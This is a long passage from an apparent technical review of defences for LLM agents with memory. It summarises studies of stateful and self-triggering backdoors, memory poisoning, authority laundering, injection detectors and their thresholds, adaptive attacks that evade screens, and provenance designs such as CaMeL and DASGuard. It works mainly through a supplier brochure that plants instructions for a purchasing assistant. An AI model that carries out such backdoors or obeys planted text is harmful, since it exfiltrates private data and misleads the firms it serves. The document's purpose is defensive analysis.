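The first row shows normal behaviour. The middle two rows matter most for testing, because a benchmark that scores only answers would miss the damage. The samples are small, apparently 30 responses per model and stage for text inference and school maths. Of five defences tried on one model and task, the most effective reduced the final-stage rate from 93.3% to 65.0%.

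This attacker needs to control both the model and the software that prepares its input, which is a lot of access. If the operator wrote that software in-house, the backdoor would not receive the stage markers it needs to activate.

An agent with memory doesn't need a separate counter, because the model can record its own progress. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out an attack over several sessions after seeing the trigger once. In their main test, the agent could access files in one session and the network in another, but never both at once. It recorded the trigger and the current stage of the attack in memory, copied private information when it could read files, and sent it out when it could use the network.

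Dai and colleagues describe the attack as a state machine. The model has learned a next stage δ(s, σ) and an action λ(s, σ) for a given current stage s and session conditions σ. If the necessary tool is missing, the agent stays in its current stage and waits. The researchers trained each transition separately, and the agent's own notes connected the transitions.

Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters completed every step of the main attack correctly in 71.7–94.7% of runs. In a version that waited until the agent had seen three different pieces of bad business news, in any order, the rate was 97–100%. In a version that required the agent to go back and collect updated data, the rate was 26–91%. Without the initial trigger, the models attempted the final step of the main attack in less than 1% of runs on average.

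The attack depends on software that automatically loads the stored notes into every new session. It also leaves evidence in memory, where a defender could look for a trigger and a stage that have nothing to do with the user's work.

### When a model's own memories are the trigger

In Dai and colleagues' attack, someone still has to supply the first trigger. *Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The attacker is the company that provides the model, which it has trained to put hidden markers in otherwise normal responses. An agent that learns from past tasks saves material from those responses, including the markers. When the agent later retrieves enough of this material, the markers trigger harmful behaviour in the model.

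The rate of harmful behavior rose from below 5% to around 90% after the agent had built up its memory. The agent's ability to improve from experience declined only slightly, so a drop in performance would not reveal the attack. Nobody outside the system has to send anything after the model is released.

An ordinary safety test misses this because it runs with empty memory. Let H(x, M) be the probability of a harmful response to request x when the agent has memory M. The test measures the average of H(x, ∅) over many requests, but after t tasks users face H(x, M_t), where M_t contains material from the model's own earlier responses. Adding more test requests changes x but leaves M empty, so even a very large test would still measure a rate below 5%.

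Filling the memory with notes from another model would probably not help either, because those notes would lack the markers. The tester has to run the agent through many tasks with its memory on and measure its behaviour throughout. Unlike with a conventional backdoor, the tester does not have to guess the trigger, because this model produces its own, and a long enough trial of ordinary work should activate the backdoor.

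*EvolvAttack* (Zou, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in agents that operate apps and websites from screenshots. The backdoor needs both a small visual trigger on the screen and related malicious entries in the agent's memory. On three small models, the attack never succeeded with empty memory, even when the trigger was present. Once the memory contained such entries, it succeeded in 84–100% of cases.

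The model itself produces the first malicious entry. Training leaves a small chance that the model will carry out the attack early, and the agent saves that action as part of its experience, which makes another malicious action more likely. In four agent systems working through recorded screenshots, the first malicious action came after 3 to 21 rounds, and the success rate eventually reached 100% in all four. Unlike Wan and colleagues' attack, this one progresses only if the visual trigger keeps appearing.

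Zou and colleagues also deleted every malicious entry from one agent system's memory at round 13, but the model wrote new ones and the attack's success rate returned to 100%. Continually adding harmless entries held it to about 50%. Deleting the planted text can end an ordinary memory-poisoning attack, but here the operator also has to replace the model that keeps writing it.

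## Screening text as it enters and as it is stored

Planted text is easier to defend against than a trained backdoor, because software can inspect it before the model reads it. A common tool is a screening classifier, which scores how closely each piece of text resembles a prompt injection. The software blocks anything that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold raises recall, the share of attacks caught, but also raises the false-positive rate.

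The purchasing assistant could have a screen at entry, between extracting a brochure's text and summarising it, or at the write step, before a note goes into memory. Li and colleagues describe a guard model at the write step. Before the agent changes its memory or a skill, the guard receives the user's request and the proposed change, and the software discards any change the guard classifies as unsafe. Most entry screens receive less information. Only one of the detectors compared in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) can take the user's request as input, so the others would classify a brochure without access to the buyer's request.

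### Why dormant text favours early screening

When the buyer types a trigger such as "thanks", the message contains nothing hostile for a screen on incoming text to detect. The screen was most likely to catch the planted instruction when the brochure arrived, before a summary or compaction could reword the instruction.

Szczepaniak and colleagues add that a condition makes an instruction easier to detect. A conditional sentence is longer and has a more distinctive structure than an unconditional command, so the wording that gets it past a model's training can also help a classifier detect it.

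Screening late has one advantage, because the planted text and its trigger first appear together when the assistant retrieves a note to answer a request. The defence in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) therefore screens memories both when the agent saves them and when it retrieves them. At retrieval, a language model compares each memory with the current request and drops any that are irrelevant or contain orders. This suits a searchable memory, which returns only a few notes at a time. In a long conversation, the software would have to recheck the whole history against every new message, which takes more computation and makes false alarms more likely.

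### Detectors tested on conditional instructions

Szczepaniak and colleagues tested four detectors in two ways. In the document test, each detector scored 3,998 harmless texts and 1,870 texts with a conditional instruction inserted. In the live test, the researchers ran Llama-3.3-70B without a defence on AgentDojo tasks, recorded every tool result, and worked out which attacks each detector would have stopped.

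PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 are text classifiers. PIShield runs the text through a separate 8-billion-parameter model and classifies that model's internal activity. DeFuse, the researchers' own detector, scores overlapping windows of 15 words and uses the highest score for the document. It takes about 1 millisecond per document, compared with 31–139 milliseconds for the others.

The ranking column shows how likely a detector is to score a random attacked text above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without a defence, 34.3% of the live attacks succeeded. (The 27.5% given earlier for this model includes runs that overflowed its context window.)

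| Detector | Ranking, documents | Recall at 1% false positives, documents | Attack success, live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, as released | 0.954 | 52.7% | 22.7% |
| PIGuard, as released | 0.891 | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| PIShield, as released | 0.740 | 13.4% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, retrained | 0.990 | 87.8% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 0.994 | 89.5% | 8.1% |
| PIShield, retrained | 0.9996 | 99.2% | 29.2% |
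| DeFuse | 0.9994 | 99.6% | 25.8%, or 3.0% at 5% false positives |

Part of the released detectors' weakness came from their thresholds. At its default setting, Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 16.5% of the conditional instructions, although a threshold that allowed 1% false positives would have caught over half. Lowering thresholds further soon makes the detectors useless. To catch every attack, PIGuard would have to flag 91.6% of harmless documents and PIShield 97.1%.

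The released detectors may also be picking up harmful wording rather than injected instructions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three of them on documents containing an instruction that took over the task but had no harmful wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were 0.005 and 0.003 for two versions of Prompt Guard 2, and 0.070 for a detector from Protect AI. Prompt Guard 2 responded to harmful wording and hardly at all to an instruction inside a document, so it would probably miss an attacker's polite request for a copy of a report.

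Retraining Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard on conditional instructions cut attack success to 7.5% and 8.1%, respectively. The detectors' design didn't change, so their earlier failures came largely from missing training examples. But the training and test attacks came from the same generator and pursued the same goals, and Szczepaniak and colleagues describe the gains as strictly limited to attacks of this kind. DeFuse caught 88.0% of attacks with sentence patterns, triggers and payloads it had not seen in training, at a 4.7% false-positive rate, though the attackers' underlying goals had appeared in training.

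The retrained versions of Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard still let 12.9% and 8.0% of immediate injections succeed. SecAlign's training stopped all immediate injections but not conditional ones, which is a good reason to use a detector and a resistant model together.

### Why document scores and live protection disagreed

As released, PIShield was the worst of the three detectors on documents and the best in live runs. The harmless documents included examples from chat training sets, which contain many harmless instructions. At its default threshold, PIShield flagged 97.6% of the harmless texts from one of these sets and none from Wikipedia, so it seems to detect any instruction, including harmless ones. Mailbox and bank records presumably contain few harmless instructions, so flagging any instruction is more useful there. In the live runs, PIShield caught 56.6% of the attacked tool results, compared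 with 17.6% for Prompt Guard 2 and 1.2% for PIGuard.

Retraining then made PIShield almost perfect on documents but much worse in live runs. Szczepaniak and colleagues had retrained it on texts cut to 256 tokens but applied it to tool results of up to 4,096. PIShield reads the model's internal activity at the last token, and in longer texts that activity no longer resembled the activity in its training examples. The 29.2% is therefore weak evidence about PIShield's design.

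DeFuse was hard to set a threshold for because it gave 4.5% of the harmless tool results a score of at least 0.9999, practically the maximum. A threshold below that cluster would flag at least 4.5% of harmless results, and the researchers found none that would flag 1%. Their procedure instead used a stricter threshold with a false-positive rate of only 0.10%, at which 25.8% of attacks succeeded. When the allowed false-positive rate was 5%, the same detector reduced attack success to 3.0%. The document test did not reveal this problem, because a detector can rank almost every attack above almost every harmless text and still have no usable threshold on other material.

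Catching more hostile text also doesn't guarantee fewer successful attacks. The retrained PIGuard caught 80.9% of attacked tool results and Prompt Guard 2 caught only 58.6%, yet slightly fewer attacks succeeded in the live test with Prompt Guard 2. Blocking an instruction that the model would have ignored anyway doesn't reduce the number of successful attacks.

In the live test, Szczepaniak and colleagues applied the detectors to records of finished runs, so they could tell which attacks a block would have stopped but not how many legitimate tasks would have failed because a detector blocked a harmless email. This limitation matters most for DeFuse's best result, where it would block one in twenty harmless tool results.

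### How false alarms add up

A detector that checks a document in pieces has many chances to raise a false alarm. Let p be the probability that it wrongly flags one harmless window, and N the number of windows. If errors in different windows are independent, the probability that it flags none of them is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In Szczepaniak and colleagues' test of document length, a 2,000-word document had 402 windows with planted text and 398 without it. With p = 0.01 and N = 402, the formula gives 1 − 0.99⁴⁰² ≈ 0.98. A detector that correctly passes 99% of harmless windows would therefore block about 98% of harmless documents of this length.

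Neighbouring windows share ten of their fifteen words, so their errors can't really be independent, but the formula still fits the measurements well. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, DeFuse flagged 30.6% of harmless 100-word documents (18 windows), 85.6% of 500-word documents (98 windows) and 98.4% of 1,000-word documents (198 windows). Solving for p gives about 2% at each length.

The remedy is to choose a false-positive rate α for the whole document and work back to the rate allowed per window:

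α_window = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

For α = 5%, an 18-window document allows a rate of 0.28% per window and a 402-window document allows 0.013%, or about one window in 7,800. The stricter threshold does not necessarily miss many attacks. In the 2,000-word documents, DeFuse could catch 96.8% of planted instructions with a threshold that flagged none of the 500 harmless ones.

A threshold set on short texts flags too many long ones. The researchers set a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless business emails, then applied it to full-length texts from other collections. It flagged 46.0% of Wikipedia articles and 83.9% of government reports, which had a median length of 6,690 words. When they cut every text to 100 words and reset the threshold on emails of that length, it flagged 8.5% of the articles and 5.5% of the reports. A firm that receives both one-page flyers and 20-page brochures needs a threshold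 that depends on length.

Many classifiers can read only a limited amount of text at once. Those in *Passing the Test You Trained On* accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens, so they have to split up a long document or leave part of it unread. The study left out two other popular detectors, which flagged every harmless piece of software documentation.

Some false alarms have causes other than length. After retraining, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 47.2% of harmless Wikipedia texts and PIGuard flagged 39.2%, while PIShield flagged 0.3%. Prompt Guard 2 flagged no more than 3% of harmless texts in any other collection, so it had apparently learned to associate Wikipedia's style with attacks. After the first of three rounds of retraining, it flagged no harmless Wikipedia texts, but it caught only 32.8% of the conditional instructions hidden in Wikipedia texts. Its overall score was highest after the third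 round, so a developer who chose by that score alone would have picked the version with the most false alarms on Wikipedia.

Hostile documents are also rare, so even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 brochures a year, of which ten are hostile. A screen with perfect recall and a 5% false-positive rate would block all ten, along with about 500 harmless brochures. Someone would then have to check about 510 brochures to find the ten attacks, or the firm would leave about 500 suppliers out of its comparisons.

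### Defences aimed at a different channel

A screen also has to be in the path that the hostile text takes. In the canary study, Wang tested three simple defences separately and then together. A memory-write filter searched for suspicious keywords before the agent saved anything. A second model checked the agent's outgoing tool queries. The third, spotlighting, put tags around tool results to mark them as documents.

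Under all four conditions, every attack on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek succeeded, both in the two-agent relay and when planted text arrived in a live tool result. Each combination had eight runs. Spotlighting reduced GPT-4o-mini's task success from 63% to 50%, which would be a difference of one run in eight.

Wang attributes the failures to a mismatch between each defence and the channel the attack used. This explanation fits the query checker well, because the checker looked only at outgoing text and the hostile text came in with tool results. The checker also made no difference in the PDF tests, where DeepSeek still carried out the instruction every time.

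The explanation fits spotlighting less well. Wang writes that spotlighting protects documents, while these attacks came through tool results. But according to the description of the experiment, the tags were placed around tool results, where the attacks arrived. Perhaps the two models ignored the tags.

The memory-write filter gave the most puzzling results. It failed in the text tests but blocked the PDF attack in all six runs on DeepSeek and all six on GPT-4o-mini. The DeepSeek result is stronger evidence that the filter works, because every PDF attack on that model had succeeded without a defence. On GPT-4o-mini only one in three had, so six failures in a row would happen about 9% of the time even if the filter had no effect.

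Wang explains the filter's failure this way: the preloaded record was in memory before the session began, so the agent never wrote it. That doesn't explain the two-agent relay, where the first agent's summary was the kind of write the filter was supposed to check. The PDF tests used the same steps with a different source document.

The paper doesn't explain this difference, and even describes the PDF result as an extension of the text-test results. The keywords may have matched the summaries of the PDFs but not those of the web page, or the filter may have failed to run in the relay. Wang released the run logs, which should show whether the filter checked those writes. Until someone examines the logs, the 12 blocked PDF runs are weak evidence for keyword filters in general.

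### Screening what goes into memory

Better filters at the write step catch many planted commands. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) compares ten configurations, including several versions of Aegis, a memory system from Karunanidhi's company. The table shows six of them. The direct attacks are commands addressed to a model, and the indirect ones come from InjecAgent. The last column covers harmless sentences that contain words detectors often associate with attacks.

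| Screen | Direct attacks caught | Indirect attacks caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI detector | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| Aegis, fixed rules only | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

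Claude Haiku 4.5 alone did slightly better than the complete Aegis system. The fixed rules' apparent effectiveness against indirect attacks came entirely from a component that searches for passwords and similar secrets. The rules written to detect injections caught none of these attacks. If a supplier planted an instruction to favour its pumps, the fixed rules would probably miss it because it would contain no password.

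Karunanidhi then tried to store 360 plainly worded false memories, such as a wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. Aegis blocked none of them. They made up only 1.2% of the memory, but the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. Fei and colleagues proved this limit for summaries, and it applies to any screen that checks only the text. A brochure's false safety certificate would therefore pass too. Some memory systems also use source labels to rank what they retrieve (see the next section).

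Instructions are harder to classify when they are dormant or divided among several records. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built 1,227 test cases in three groups: one openly harmful record, several records that are harmful only together, and one record that is harmful only in a certain context. Checks at the write step, such as comparing a new record with existing ones, stopped much of the first group but didn't reliably stop the other two. Gao and colleagues conclude that a write-time screen must either admit records that look plausible or block so much that the memory loses its value.

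This seems to contradict the high scores of DeFuse and the retrained detectors, which also screen instructions before anything has triggered them. Part of the difference is that a consistency check tests whether a record fits the information the system already has, whereas Szczepaniak and colleagues trained their detectors to recognise conditional wording. The harmless texts also differ. DeFuse was trained on ordinary business emails, which probably contain few standing instructions to software. An assistant's memory should contain many, such as a buyer's request to show prices without tax whenever the assistant compares suppliers. A detector trained on emails might block many of these legitimate preferences, but none of these studies tested that.

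Screens at the write step seem to disrupt ordinary use less than screens at the read step. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran both on harmless conversations, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge for each. The write-time check blocked 9 of 2,250 conversation turns (0.4%). The read-time check dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, and in a sample of 50 dropped memories, only two had content that justified dropping them.

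The system retrieved ten memories for each question, so errors compound here too. If errors were independent, a 2.2% error rate would wrongly remove at least one memory from 20% of questions. The measured figure was 14.9%, probably because the wrongly removed memories tended to be retrieved for the same questions. Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy from either check, but could have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

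Bhowmik points out that a write-time check runs once on each turn and receives the whole turn and its speaker. The read-time check receives only a short extract and runs again whenever the system retrieves it. The two checks also used different prompts, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from their position in the pipeline.

### Attackers who adapt to the screen

Adaptive attackers usually find wording that a screen lets through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke all twelve defences they tested, including four detectors. Their attack success rate was over 90% against three of the detectors and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked harmless out of context, so a stricter threshold would also have blocked more legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against careless or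 opportunistic attackers.

Their automated attacker saw the detector's score after each attempt. A supplier who sends a brochure to a firm doesn't see this score, but many popular detectors are free to download, so the supplier could practise on a copy. Szczepaniak and colleagues have not tested DeFuse against an attacker who rewords the condition to avoid detection, so the 3.0% applies only to attackers who don't know about DeFuse.

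Some developers have responded by training detectors against attacks that adapt. *WARD* (2026) introduces a guard for web-browsing agents, trained against an attacker that keeps searching for ways past it. The guard maintained near-perfect recall even when hostile pages also contained text aimed at it. Its developers designed these tests, so an outside team using a different method of attack could still find weaknesses.

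Other results suggest that adaptive attacks remain a problem. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average with a small Qwen model, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. The true gap is probably smaller, because the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable.

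The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested models rather than separate screens. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker was limited to 150 queries and 66% when the attacker had the full budget. If screens behave similarly, a firm can hinder attackers by limiting repeated submissions and not telling senders which documents it has blocked.

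## Tracking where text came from across steps

A screen that reads only the text cannot reject a false certificate worded like a true one. A source label stays with a piece of text and records where it came from, so the software can judge the text by its origin as well as its wording. Tan and colleagues built their defence, DASGuard, on the rule that an agent may use untrusted text as data, but the text may not become a future instruction or choose the target of a high-risk action unless the user clearly allows it. Under this rule, the purchasing assistant could quote a price from Supplier B's brochure, but it could not adopt the brochure's rule for ranking suppliers or send an order to an address that only the brochure gives.

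Enforcing such a rule is a form of information-flow control, an older security technique. The software attaches labels to data, passes them on to whatever it computes from the data, and checks them before doing anything sensitive. In an ordinary program, the software can trace which variables went into a result, but a language model reads everything in its context at once and leaves no record of which parts it used to write new text.

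### The label's route through the purchasing assistant

Suppose Supplier B's brochure falsely claims approval for drinking water. The label "Supplier B's brochure" should stay with that claim at every step, but the software can drop it at each one:

| Step | Text after the step | How the label gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Approved for drinking water | The parser returns bare text |
| Summarise | Supplier B's pumps are approved for drinking water | The model writes a new sentence, and nothing links it to the old one |
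| Store | Use Supplier B for drinking-water jobs | The memory lists the assistant as the author |
| Retrieve | Use Supplier B for drinking-water jobs | The search returns the note without its record |

By the third step of a pipeline, a supplier's claim can look like the firm's own policy. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this laundering in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. In attack cases they adapted from AgentDojo, a small Qwen model recorded outside text in memory as the user's history or an established procedure 99.0% of the time. Only 8.3% of the attacks then succeeded, so the attack success rate was a poor indicator of how many notes had lost their source.

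Their remedy is that rewriting may keep information but may not raise its authority:

authority(claim) ≤ the lowest authority among the sources that support the claim

The levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The platform assigns them, and the model that writes the memory can't change them. Before a tool call, the software finds the memories that supplied the call's details, such as a recipient or account, and takes the lowest level among them. Reading a page requires only the external level, but making a purchase or sending an email requires the user's recorded confirmation.

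The rule applies to each claim separately. If a whole note took the label of its least trusted source, nearly everything in the purchasing assistant's memory would soon count as external, because most of what the firm knows about suppliers comes from suppliers. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) calls this label creep. The paper's design, which protects private records, gives each summary the restrictions of every record it draws on.

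Writing the source into the note's text did not help. When Xu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B include readable source cues but left out the check on actions, 96.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 86.7% without the cues. With Llama3-8B, all attacks succeeded with or without the cues. When the software checked the labels, no attack succeeded and every harmless action went through.

That perfect score partly reflects the test's design. Every harmless high-risk action came with a recorded confirmation and no attack did, so checking for confirmations was certain to separate them. The experiment didn't measure how often real users would have to confirm actions, or whether they would read what they were confirming. The result also depends on the records being genuine and complete. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they deleted 20% of the source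 records, no attacks succeeded, but the success rate for harmless actions fell to 81.4%.

Fei and colleagues' design carries the user's messages past compaction and guards against forgery. As each message arrives, the software uses a secret key to compute a tag for it. After compaction, it checks that the tags are valid, the messages are in order and none is missing. The order check stops an attacker from replaying an old approval, which would still have a valid tag, and the completeness check detects a missing cancellation. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions. The design withstood all eight adaptive attacks the researchers tried.

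*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes labelling every memory entry and marking retrieved memory as data that the agent cannot execute. Separating memory by role is probably not enough by itself, since it reduced memory attacks in *From Storage to Steering* (2026) but did not eliminate them.

### Which sources count

Software can enforce a rule about a claim's sources only if it can identify those sources. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, tested a case close to the purchasing assistant. In one session, an agent summarised a vendor's document into memory under the user's name. In a later session, it retrieved only the summary and could then make a sensitive tool call. In a scripted version of the test, a cryptographic signature on the summary didn't stop the attack, because it identified the account that saved the summary but not the document being summarised.

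MemLineage links each new note to the texts in the model's context when it wrote the note. Each link has a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the text influenced the note, and the note takes the least trusted label among the texts whose weight exceeds a threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex made the sensitive call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. GPT-5.4-mini made it in 2 of 10 trials without a defence and in none of 10 with MemLineage, a difference that could easily be chance.

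The weights create a weakness when text goes through many rewrites. In one scripted test, the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each later link had 70% of the weight before it:

w(K) = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

The first five weights are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would keep the label for four rewrites and lose it at the fifth. MemLineage treats a note with no strong link as trusted, so the supplier's claim would then go straight from external to trusted. An operator can reverse that default or count every text in the context as a full source, but both options label more harmless notes as untrusted. Ouyang and Hou chose these weights themselves, so the test doesn't show how quickly influence fades in a real model.

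### CaMeL

CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids much of this guesswork by deciding what the agent will do before it reads anything untrusted. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to divide an agent between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

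1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted data. It writes a short program that sets out the tool calls and any conditions.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's output in a variable. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. If the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
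4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and tracks which later values depend on it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies. One policy might forbid sending private data to anybody not allowed to read it.

Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to summarise Supplier B's brochure and email the summary to the purchasing manager. The program reads the file, has the quarantined model summarise it and sends one email to the manager. If the brochure contains a hidden command to email an outsider as well, that command reaches only the quarantined model. It may spoil the summary, but it can't add a second email to the program.

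The fixed plan protects the choice and sequence of actions but not the data that goes into them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called branch steering. Suppose the buyer tells the agent to buy from Supplier B if its pumps have drinking-water approval, and to ask otherwise. The program contains both branches, and the false claim of approval leads the agent to buy the pumps while following the buyer's plan exactly. Policies on the tags may stop some of these attacks, but only if someone has written a suitable one.

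CaMeL also works poorly when untrusted data determines the steps, as when a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests. Agents that operate a screen have a similar problem because they normally look at the screen before each action. Foerster and colleagues had the planner prepare for possible screens in advance. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

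The fixed plan works well against planted commands when agents use ordinary tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models, with no security policies. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when every agent used it. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since no attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

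### Messages between agents

The attacks that still succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration with three agents, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the database, which contained a planted command. The coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the planted command and added an email to an outside address. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. A compaction summary placed in the user's position likewise gives planted text the authority of a user request.

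Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' fix, divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner has no access to the contents of the variables. This reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% to zero, but the share of professional tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 points. The published rates imply only about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs before the change, but all of them used the same route, which an attacker who knew about it could target.

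Untrusted text can also reach the planner through memory. Xu and colleagues point out that CaMeL was not designed to preserve a source's authority when a model rewrites text into memory. If next month's planner receives the assistant's notes as trusted background, a claim from a brochure could arrive without its tags.

### DASGuard

DASGuard leaves the agent free to plan as it goes and instead inspects each proposed tool call or file change before it takes effect:

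1. **Label the sources.** DASGuard keeps a graph that links each piece of text to the text it came from. Messages from the user and the system are trusted. Files in the workspace count as clean unless they overlap with something DASGuard has already flagged, and everything else is untrusted.
2. **Look for instructions.** It makes a proposed file change on a hidden copy and scans the changed parts for text that could control the agent. A passage s gets the highest of three scores, D(s) = max{R(s), E(s), M(s)}, for a match to fixed rules, similarity to known examples and a match to earlier findings. DASGuard also joins nearby fragments that form an instruction together.
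3. **Attribute the text.** It scores each suspicious passage by its source, its effect, its destination (such as memory or a skill) and whether the user or system clearly authorised it.
4. **Decide.** It blocks unauthorised text that would cause an outside action or change the agent's protected instructions, and it keeps authorised text. It cleans other high-risk text from untrusted sources and saves the cleaned copy. Cleaning can mean deleting a passage, quoting it as somebody's claim or marking it as unverified.

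If a brochure told the assistant to list Supplier B first in every comparison, DASGuard should let the assistant save the brochure's prices but stop it from saving the instruction as a standing rule. If the buyer had asked for that order, the assistant could keep the rule.

The labels depend partly on the detector. If DASGuard misses an instruction when the agent saves it, the text becomes part of a workspace file and counts as clean from then on. A rule phrased as an ordinary fact about the firm could get a better label this way without anyone forging a label.

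### Results on ClawTrojan

Tan and colleagues compared DASGuard with other defences on ClawTrojan, their benchmark of attacks fitted to undefended GPT-5.4. The table shows selected results with that model.

| Defence | Attack success, steps | Attack success, full chains | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| StruQ (separates instructions from data in the prompt) | 93.8% | 85.5% | 1.1% |
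| PromptShield-8B (detector) | 88.7% | 77.9% | 3.3% |
| Adaptation of CaMeL | 74.3% | 52.5% | 5.4% |
| DASGuard | 15.8% | 5.9% | 13.0% |
| DASGuard without source labels | 92.7% | 82.6% | Not reported |

Without source labels, DASGuard was barely better than no defence. This shows that the design depends on the labels, but not that labels alone would reduce attack success to 15.8%. The attribution score and the decision to clean a passage both use the labels, so removing them also disables much of the rest of the defence. Removing the record of earlier findings raised attack success only to 20.1%.

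DASGuard worked less well against falsified documents, where attacks succeeded in 29.0% of attacked steps, than against information leaks, where they succeeded in 12.2%. These rates exclude partial failures, in which the defence stopped the main harm but left some unsafe text. That text could affect later steps in a system that reuses its files.

The false-positive rates come from 92 steps in 23 control samples, so 13.0% is 12 false positives and 1.1% is one. The 95% interval for DASGuard's rate is about 8–21%, but it should probably be wider because steps from the same sample resemble each other. Some controls were designed to look security-relevant, so the rate could be lower in ordinary work. But a firm whose assistant handles hundreds of harmless steps a day would still need to test DASGuard on its own tasks, since even an 8% rate would mean frequent interruptions.

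The same team designed the attacks and the defence, and did not test an adaptive attacker. Tan and colleagues suggest that such an attacker might hide instructions in specialist prose, spread them over many files or imitate the workspace's own conventions. The 15.8% figure therefore applies to attacks written without DASGuard in mind.

The 74.3% for CaMeL needs even more careful interpretation, because Tan and colleagues tested an adaptation that checks data flows and permissions in their simulated workspace. CaMeL's main guarantee comes from a planner that never reads untrusted data. Adding a check to an agent that reads its own files and chooses its next action can't provide that guarantee. The result also depends on the policies and on how the adaptation labels files that were poisoned before the test began. For example, 90.2% of steps in attacks that leak information still succeeded,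 although CaMeL's reader tags are meant to prevent such leaks when a policy uses them.

The result is still useful to anyone considering a CaMeL-style check for an existing file-based agent, because this version failed to stop most attacks. It doesn't show how often the complete CaMeL design would fail. Peters-Gill and colleagues' near-zero rates don't show that either, because AgentDojo's attacks don't persist in memory or files between requests. A fair test would run the complete design on attacks like ClawTrojan's and state the labels and policies for every stored file.

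### Tracing an attack afterwards

Investigators can also look for the source of a harmful action afterward. In the canary study, Wang compared each outgoing tool call with everything the agent had read, checking for shared words and strings of at least four characters. A source counted as a match if it shared three of these with the call or covered at least 20% of the call's text. This method traced the attack correctly in all 22 compromised runs examined, with no false matches.

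These cases were easy because each agent had copied the canary exactly into an outgoing message and had read very little else that could match by accident.

Rewriting can remove the overlap completely. If "approved for drinking water" in a brochure becomes "suitable for potable supplies" in the assistant's note, the two phrases share no word of four letters or more. Two honest brochures could easily share "pumps", "seals" and "price", and Wang's rule would connect a recommendation to both. In a memory full of similar documents, the method would probably miss real sources and report false ones.

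A correct trace also doesn't identify the harmful action. In one of Wang's scenarios, the expected report to the supervisor and the extra report to the attacker came from the same memory record. The reports differed in their recipient, so a defence needs a rule about who may choose the recipient.

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, tried to trace text through rewriting with a tool called NeuroTaint. It saves source labels with stored memories, then compares an action with its possible sources by exact wording, partial wording and meaning. If it finds no match, it asks another model whether the agent would still have acted if the source had said something neutral. That last test is for text that changes which tool the agent calls without appearing in the call. (The next section covers defences that actually run the step again.)

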